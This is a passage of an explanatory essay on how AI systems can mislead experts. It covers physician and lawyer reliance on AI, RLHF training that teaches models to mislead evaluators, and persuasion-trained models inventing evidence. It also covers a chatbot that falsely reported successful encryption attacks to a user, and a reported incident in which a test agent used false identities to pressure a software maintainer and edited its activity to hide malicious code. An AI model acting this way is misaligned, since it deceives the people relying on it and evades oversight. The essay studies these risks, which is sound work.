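In these experiments the researchers controlled the advice, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied mistakes that an AI system made by itself. Their system, CORA, searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and links its answers to what it finds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 dermatology questions, each before and after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

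The physicians also judged whether at least one source supported CORA's answer. The table shows what they did when they had disagreed with CORA and either they or CORA was right.

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician gave up a correct answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

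The physicians usually resisted wrong answers that seemed to lack support, but they gave up most of their correct answers when a source seemed to favour CORA. The numbers in the bottom row are small. The study also can't prove that the citations caused the change, because a physician who was already starting to accept CORA's answer may have judged its sources more favourably. To test this, researchers would have to choose at random which wrong answers come with supportive-looking sources.

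CORA did more good than harm because it was usually right. Suppose a system is right with probability *a*, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the physicians' mistakes. In the study, physicians were wrong 29.2 percent of the time at first and took up correct advice in 64.3 percent of such cases. They were right 70.8 percent of the time and gave in to wrong advice in 35.4 percent of such cases. So

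gain = 0.292 × 0.643 × *a*

loss = 0.708 × 0.354 × (1 − *a*)

The two are equal when *a* is about 0.57. If physicians always reacted at these rates, a system that was right 90 percent of the time would raise their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. One that was right half the time, like the flawed advice in the Pakistani trial, would lower it by about 3 points. An AI system can therefore help an expert on average and still mislead them in particular cases.

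The physicians also trusted CORA too little at times. They did not reach the correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they started out wrong and CORA was right. CORA was right on about 88 percent of the 192 questions that three physicians had each assessed, so the physicians would probably have been more accurate in the end if they had copied its answers.

Physicians may rely less on AI in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians with the chatbot from those of physicians without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison wasn't designed to show how physicians respond to a wrong recommendation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised evidence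 comes from written cases. In these cases, physicians can't examine the patient or ask further questions.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have exposed many errors that lawyers accepted from AI systems. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*. Lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief in a US federal court that cited six judicial opinions ChatGPT had invented, with fabricated quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the opinions, the passenger's lawyers vouched for them, and the judge sanctioned the passenger's lawyers for bad faith.

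In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal judge in Colorado found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief, some of them to invented cases. In Australia, a King's Counsel (a senior barrister) apologised after filing submissions in a murder case that cited nonexistent judgments. Professional bodies have published warnings and guidance since 2024, but Restrepo and colleagues cite another decision about such errors, made by an American appeal court in 2026.

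These lawyers were working in their own profession and could have looked up each case in minutes. Several said they had not known that a chatbot could invent a case, or had thought it worked like a legal database. They misunderstood the tool and did not need to be persuaded by anything it argued. We also can't tell from these incidents how often chatbots mislead lawyers, because nobody counts the lawyers who caught an invented case before filing.

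Checking a few citations gives little protection. If a brief has 30 citations and one is invented, a lawyer who looks up five at random has a one in six chance of finding it. Restrepo and colleagues add that a long run of correct text makes readers less careful. That is plausible, and Dratsch's team used the same idea when it made the first ten mammogram suggestions correct. Restrepo's team also claims that a chatbot's switch from correct to invented text can be calculated, but the calculation uses a drastically simplified model and doesn't show when real chatbots will switch.

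### AI-written papers in peer review

GPTZero found invented references in papers that NeurIPS had accepted, which shows that expert reviewers, like these lawyers, often don't look up citations. Two other tests measured whether experts accept text written by an AI system.

In 2023 Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write abstracts from the titles of real medical papers, so it invented the results. Reviewers who knew that some of the abstracts were generated mistook 32 percent of the generated ones for real and wrongly flagged 14 percent of the real ones. The reviewers saw only abstracts, and ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then.

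In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its own system to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system. One paper scored high enough to be accepted, and the company withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept papers more readily than the main conference. The result shows that an AI system could write a paper reviewers would accept, but not that it had misled them, because the paper wasn't written to support a false claim. To test whether AI-written papers can mislead reviewers, researchers would need to submit papers they knew to be false along with sound ones, and compare how often reviewers accepted each.

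### Training a system to win approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards correct answers only when the raters can recognise them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave evaluators only three to ten minutes to judge each answer to questions about long texts and to programming problems. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, but training on human approval made their answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

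The models in that study are now old, but later work has found a similar problem with newer ones. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical London criminal trials. When they rewarded a model almost entirely for how far it moved a juror towards conviction, the amount of evidence it invented when facing a stubborn juror rose from about one piece per trial to more than six.

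The experiment shows how models can learn to manipulate without being told to lie. The juror was another language model, so people might not have believed the inventions. Training also made the models worse at recognising their own inventions as false, which makes manipulation harder to distinguish from error. The models best balanced honesty and persuasiveness when they were penalised for misleading tactics and given guidance and examples of honest persuasion.

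Sycophancy is a particular risk for experts, because they often already have a theory when they consult an AI system. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested language models on 61 clinical cases, adding either helpful or misleading information from a clinician. This input could steer the models towards harmful recommendations as well as accurate ones. A physician with a mistaken theory may then mistake the system's agreement for a second opinion.

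Suppose a chatbot agrees with 90 percent of an expert's correct theories and 80 percent of the wrong ones. If the expert thinks a theory has an even chance of being right, the chatbot's agreement should raise that estimate to only 53 percent. An expert who thinks of the chatbot as an independent colleague will give its agreement far more weight, which may help explain how people develop false breakthroughs with chatbots.

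### Experiments on the public

The experiments on deliberate manipulation show that language models can be very persuasive, but people sometimes misread who was persuaded. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The experts in that study competed with the AI systems to persuade other people, so it doesn't directly show how easily an AI system can persuade an expert.

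*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether AI systems persuade people of falsehoods as easily as they correct them. In total, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with a language model. In the first experiment, the researchers instructed a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards to argue either for or against the theory. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative, but, as with the Dr Fox lecture, a good rating doesn't show that anyone learned something true.

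The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive as the one without safeguards. In a typical conversation it made about 13 checkable claims about the theory, and when it argued in favour, almost a quarter of them were false. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief, but only by 4.6 points. An AI system can therefore mislead people somewhat by choosing which facts to mention, even when most of its claims are true. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. The later model GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for the theories.

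*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to a technical judgement, on physics, probability, logic and general facts. The participants were undergraduates in three experiments and American adults recruited online in the fourth. Each answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer.

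In the last discussion of the third experiment, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average. When participants had learned the correct answer after each earlier discussion, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 21 percent of them, and one that had been right four times persuaded 67 percent. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had been wrong persuaded 48 percent and the one that had been right persuaded 38 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

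Jones and colleagues also found that flattery and misleading statements were each associated with about 50% higher odds that a participant would come to agree. When a chatbot appealed to authority, the odds were a little over half as high as when it didn't. These are correlations, and a chatbot may flatter someone because they have begun to agree. But flattery in a chatbot's first message was also associated with agreement, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation.

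The result for appeals to authority is weaker. They appeared in only 6 percent of conversations, and the link disappeared when the researchers considered all the tactics together. Flattery isn't essential to persuasion. GPT-5, used in the fourth experiment, flattered people much less than the earlier GPT-4.5. In first conversations it still persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50 percent.

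### Which results are likely to apply to experts?

The finding about feedback probably does apply. A radiologist may not learn for months whether a reading was right, and an investor may wait years to learn whether a device works. Until then, neither can tell a reliable AI system from an unreliable one by its results. An expert can get feedback sooner by asking the system questions they already know the answers to.

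Experts should resist false claims better within their own field. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who started with the right answer were harder to mislead the more confident they were. Using a model, the researchers estimated that such people had an 82 percent chance of being persuaded of a falsehood when they were 50 percent confident, and a 60 percent chance when they were 90 percent confident. But confidence helps only if it is justified, and 45 percent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. When experts judge claims outside their specialty, or claims so new that nobody knows the answer, they may be little better protected than the students were.

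Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers but were no better at resisting persuasion. This is weak evidence about real experts, because only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced".

The size of the effects on the public shouldn't be assumed to hold for experts. The participants spent a few minutes on questions that had no consequences for them, while an engineer assessing an investment can consult colleagues, read the original papers and run a test. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) used language models to add emotional wording to bad arguments without changing their logic. Readers' scores for identifying the type of fallacy fell by 14.5 percent. But the arguments were short textbook examples, and it is unclear whether a change of tone would affect a physicist reading a technical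 report in the same way.

None of these studies tested whether an AI system instructed to mislead can persuade specialists to accept a false technical claim in their own field. A good experiment would give specialists new claims, some true and some false, along with the time and sources they would normally have. One group would work without AI, another would use an honest AI system, and a third would use one instructed to argue for the false claims. The researchers would record which claims each specialist accepted and how much money they would risk on them.

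Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 20 percent of specialists accept a false claim without AI and 35 percent accept it after talking to the misleading system. If each judges one false claim, the researchers would need about 135 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, or about 400 specialists in all. The trial in Pakistan had 22 physicians in each group, although each judged six cases.

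## What would manipulation of experts by AI look like, and what would resist it?

The people behind the earlier cases had limited time. Aldo Bonassoli copied Elf's oil surveys by hand, and Jan Hendrik Schön made his devices and processed his data almost entirely alone. A language model can write a technical report in minutes and rewrite it for an electrochemist or an investor. It can also answer each objection as soon as the reader raises it, and produce another argument if the reader rejects the first.

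Scientists have often used appearance to decide what to read. NeuroLogica Blog's *The New Crank Assault on Scientists* (2025) describes how people with homemade theories used to mail hundreds of pages to academics, most of whom threw them away unread. One later theory, the Time Cube, had an almost unreadable website. A chatbot can give the same kind of theory an abstract, numbered equations and a list of references, so a scientist has to read much further to find out that it is wrong.

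AI systems also lack some advantages that human claimants had. A chatbot has no career like Martin Fleischmann's to lend weight to a claim, and it can't carry a machine into a room and run it. It needs a person for both. But an AI system with internet access can invent supporters, as the UK's AI Security Institute discovered in July 2026.

### What fifty attempts can do

Suppose a reviewer misses the flaw in a bad argument 5 percent of the time. If a promoter uses an AI system to produce 50 flawed arguments for a false claim, the chance that at least one gets past the reviewer is

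1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The reviewer still catches 47 or 48 of the 50 on average, but the promoter needs only one success.

The 92 percent figure assumes that the attempts are independent, with the reviewer having a 5 percent chance of missing the flaw in each one. That will often be untrue. If all 50 arguments are rewordings of one flaw that 5 percent of reviewers don't understand, those reviewers will accept the first argument and the rest will reject all 50, so 50 attempts succeed no more often than one. But a promoter can also learn from each rejection. If the chance of a miss starts at 5 percent and rises by one percentage point with every attempt, the chance of at least one success passes 92 percent after only 18 attempts.

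The obvious remedy is to limit the number of attempts, but people with true claims also argue them badly at first and need a chance to revise. The table assumes that the reviewer accepts a sound argument 60 percent of the time and all attempts are independent.

| Attempts allowed | False claim gets through | True claim gets through | Acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by |
|---|---|---|---|
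| 1 | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| 3 | 14% | 94% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 40% | over 99% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 92% | over 99% | 1.1 |

Three attempts give an honest claimant most of the benefit of revising. With 50, acceptance is almost no evidence at all.

A second reviewer helps too. If two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, both will miss a flaw only 0.25 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of 50 flawed arguments gets past both is about 12 percent. But any limit on the number of arguments works only if the reviewers know which ones come from the same source, and a promoter can submit them under different names.

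### False breakthroughs developed with chatbots

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he talked to it for 300 hours, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million in reply. He came to believe he had found a mathematical theory that could break the encryption protecting global payments. The story comes from *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation.

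He had doubts, and asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether the theory was real. It reassured him every time, but these answers were far from independent because each one continued the same conversation. The chatbot also supplied the tests. It wrote real programs to attack the encryption and reported success even though they made little progress. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the newspaper consulted, said the work blurred exact mathematical terms with looser meanings of the same words.

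Brooks wrote to security experts and government agencies. The only reply came from a mathematician at a US agency, who asked for proof. Someone could easily have tested the claim decisively by encrypting a short message with a key that neither Brooks nor the chatbot had, and asking them to read it. The chance of guessing an ordinary 128-bit key is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

Brooks finally described the whole theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, in his first message, and it put the chance that the theory was true at close to zero. But when the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 parts of the original ChatGPT conversation to continue, both encouraged the theory much as ChatGPT had. Gemini's earlier rejection therefore doesn't show that it is a better judge in general.

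Brooks had not finished high school, so his case is a poor guide to how trained people behave. Specialists also disagreed about whether he was mentally ill at the time, which makes it harder to tell how much of the belief came from the chatbot. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), he is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and says its product drew him into delusion and destroyed his reputation. OpenAI told the newspaper in 2025 that it was investing in improving the model's behaviour.

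Enough people had similar experiences that eggsyntax, a user of the forum LessWrong, wrote a guide for them, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025). Its warning signs include a long conversation, a chatbot's assurance that the idea is important, an idea that mixes several fields, and no peer-reviewed publications in the area. A physicist with a theory of consciousness might show the same signs as a recruiter with one. But the guide gives no figures on how many of the people affected had technical training. One commenter doubted that anyone skilled enough to do new research could develop a whole theory without noticing that it was made up.

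The guide recommends showing the idea to a different model with its memory switched off, without saying whose idea it is, and deciding beforehand how much weight to give the answer. It warns against taking any criticism back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away. It then recommends writing down a prediction that could fail and testing it. Another commenter objected that plenty of good science makes no such prediction, and suggested asking first whether the person knows the current state of the field.

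Trained people have announced false breakthroughs involving a chatbot. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and some of the company's researchers repeated the claim. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing work that he had missed, according to an article from The Decoder that SoylentNews reposted. The researchers admitted the mistake. Nothing in the article suggests that GPT-5 had persuaded them to make the claim. They had misread the website's label, and could have avoided the error by asking Bloom.

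### The agent and the software maintainer

The known event that comes closest to an AI system manipulating an expert was an accident. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could solve a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes how some of the agents acted against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

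The agent was in effect making a false technical claim to a specialist who knew the project, namely that the code was fit to use. Its invented supporters added no independent evidence, just as endorsements add none when they come from people who all saw the same demonstration. A maintainer can ignore the supporters and judge the code by reading it.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the conditions were unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and in some runs the instructions mistakenly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. Ten of the 122 runs involved unauthorised actions, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI could not tell how far the agent had treated the situation as fictional, and it found no real-world harm.

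This is the account of AISI itself, which declined interview requests from Scientific American but plans an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would refuse. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. A mathematician who read one manuscript each working day would need nearly three years to read them all. For many results, OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a language that lets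 a computer check every step.

To use Lean, someone writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in code. If Lean accepts the code, and its author hasn't left a marked gap or added extra assumptions, the statement follows from the definitions and the usual axioms. Lean will reject 50 flawed proofs of a false statement as reliably as one, however eloquent they are, unless the checker itself has a fault.

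Many of the results lacked this protection, since about 42 percent of the main ones had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error in an argument on which the other two depended. It also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that experts detected the error.

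Even a complete Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the formal statement matches the claim. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it has no generally accepted proof. Suppose someone mistakenly defines a prime as 2 or any odd number above 1. The proof is then trivial, because 4 is 2 + 2 and every larger even number is 3 plus an odd number above 1. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would not be about primes. Standard definitions from a shared library make such mistakes less likely, but a person still has to read the statement.

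Some of the Lean code in OpenAI's release did not match the manuscripts it came with. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the Xena Project, a blog about formal proof, which found that about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code did not have their main result stated in the code. One manuscript claimed to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that a manuscript came with Lean code could easily assume that the computer had checked its main result.

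The written proof can also differ from the one that Lean checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found this mismatch in OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, announced in September. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says that its models may have found two proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but mathematicians who study the written proof may be learning a wrong argument. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. People can still compare a particular text with its translation.

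In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't followed the arguments himself. He is right, but anyone with a computer can rerun Lean's check, which isn't possible with a professor's opinion.

A formal proof also can't show that a result is new or important, or settle a claim about the physical world. Lean could confirm that Joseph Newman's motor would produce surplus energy if certain equations held, but someone would still have to test the motor to find out whether those equations describe it.

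### The missing failures

Readers also need to know how many problems the model failed to solve. When OpenAI published ten earlier results that August, Willison (2026) noted that it gave the cost of each success but not the number of failures. In October, the company did report how many problems the model had attempted. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants it to also publish the problems the model could not solve. He expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

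When a model attempts more problems to get the same number of correct solutions, a larger share of the proofs that reviewers accept will be wrong, even if the reviewers are just as careful. Suppose a model correctly solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes flawed proofs for the other 3,600. Reviewers who accept every correct proof and miss 5 percent of the flawed ones will accept 180 flawed proofs, so 31 percent of the accepted proofs will be wrong. If the model had instead solved 400 of 800 problems, the same reviewers would have accepted 20 flawed proofs, and about 5 percent of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

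### A second AI as judge

A reviewer with too much to read may ask another AI system to check it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts and getting the reply that at least one of the best-known results was "a serious hallucination". That reply doesn't show that the proof is wrong, just as ChatGPT's praise didn't show that Brooks was right.

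*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI models as judges. The models saw medical images, charts and other pictures, each with a question and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. Some answers came with an explanation.

| | Answer alone | Answer with a plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42% | 30% |
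| Correct answers rejected | 23% | 13% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, correct or not, without clearly improving or reducing their ability to tell the two apart. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain ones. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept that answer more than a third of the time.

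Even without an explanation, these judges' acceptance of an answer was weak evidence that it was correct. They accepted about 77 percent of correct answers and 58 percent of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. With a plain explanation, the ratio was 1.2.

The experiment used questions about pictures, so the figures may not hold for research arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, while the open models, all fairly small, did worst. Where possible, it seems sensible to give an AI judge the data without the claimant's commentary. This won't work for a mathematical proof, because the judge has to check the argument itself.

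An AI judge may also miss the same flaws as the human reviewer. Suppose it catches 80 percent of the flaws that the reviewer misses. Together they miss 1 percent of flaws, and at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds 39 percent of the time. If the judge catches only 20 percent of the flaws that the reviewer misses, together they miss 4 percent, and at least one attempt succeeds 87 percent of the time. A promoter with access to the same judge can test every argument on it in private and submit only those that pass, so that the judge stops none of them.

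### Replication and control of the evidence

A laboratory that repeats an experiment doesn't have to rely on the original argument. Pure LK-99 doesn't conduct electricity, however persuasively someone describes it. But replication is slow, and an AI system can write a false report of a successful replication as easily as the original claim. Readers therefore need to contact the laboratory independently, as they would with the unnamed company in Toner-Rodgers's paper.

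Mathematicians can check a published proof without repeating the process that produced it, but they can't check how well OpenAI's model performs, because the company has released neither the model nor the prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power used.

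Outsiders have even less to work with when the company withholds the proof. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times. That is a reasonable precaution, but until the proof appears, other mathematicians can't examine it, just as the engineers could see only the outside of the E-Cat.

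Brooks had given up control of almost all his evidence. ChatGPT supplied the theory, wrote the programs, reported the results and explained why the experts were not replying. An engineer using an AI system can avoid this by having someone else choose the test, running it on a computer that the system can't alter, and reading the results directly. During the AISI incident, a member of the public who was suspicious of a piece of code similarly opened it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage.

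### AI as a finder of errors

AI systems also help experts find mistakes, and a reviewer who refused to use them would lose that help. GPT-5's search for Erdős problems led to an embarrassing announcement, but it also filled gaps in a specialist's knowledge of his own subject. Willison says Anthropic has used Claude to find weaknesses in cryptography. Gemini's reply helped Brooks give up a false theory that ChatGPT had supported for weeks.

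Researchers report wider benefits too. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who first dismissed the models as too unreliable and later used them to prove new results in a day instead of weeks or months. Andrew Strominger, a physicist at Harvard, expected little when he took OpenAI a problem that a group of researchers had been unable to solve, but its model quickly worked through it (Harvard Gazette, 2026). People chose to report these successes, so they don't show how often AI finds an expert's errors or introduces new ones.

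Repeated attempts can also help the reviewer. If an AI system finds a particular flaw 20 percent of the time, ten independent searches will find it at least once 89 percent of the time. The system will also report flaws that aren't there, but an expert can check each reported flaw separately. Checking whether a sign on page 12 is wrong usually takes far less work than deciding whether a whole paper is right. An expert is therefore safer asking an AI system to point to a specific error than asking it whether to believe the claim.

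This advantage disappears if there are too many alarms for an expert to check. If each search produces three false alarms, ten searches could produce as many as 30. A company that wanted to discredit a competitor's sound result could generate thousands.
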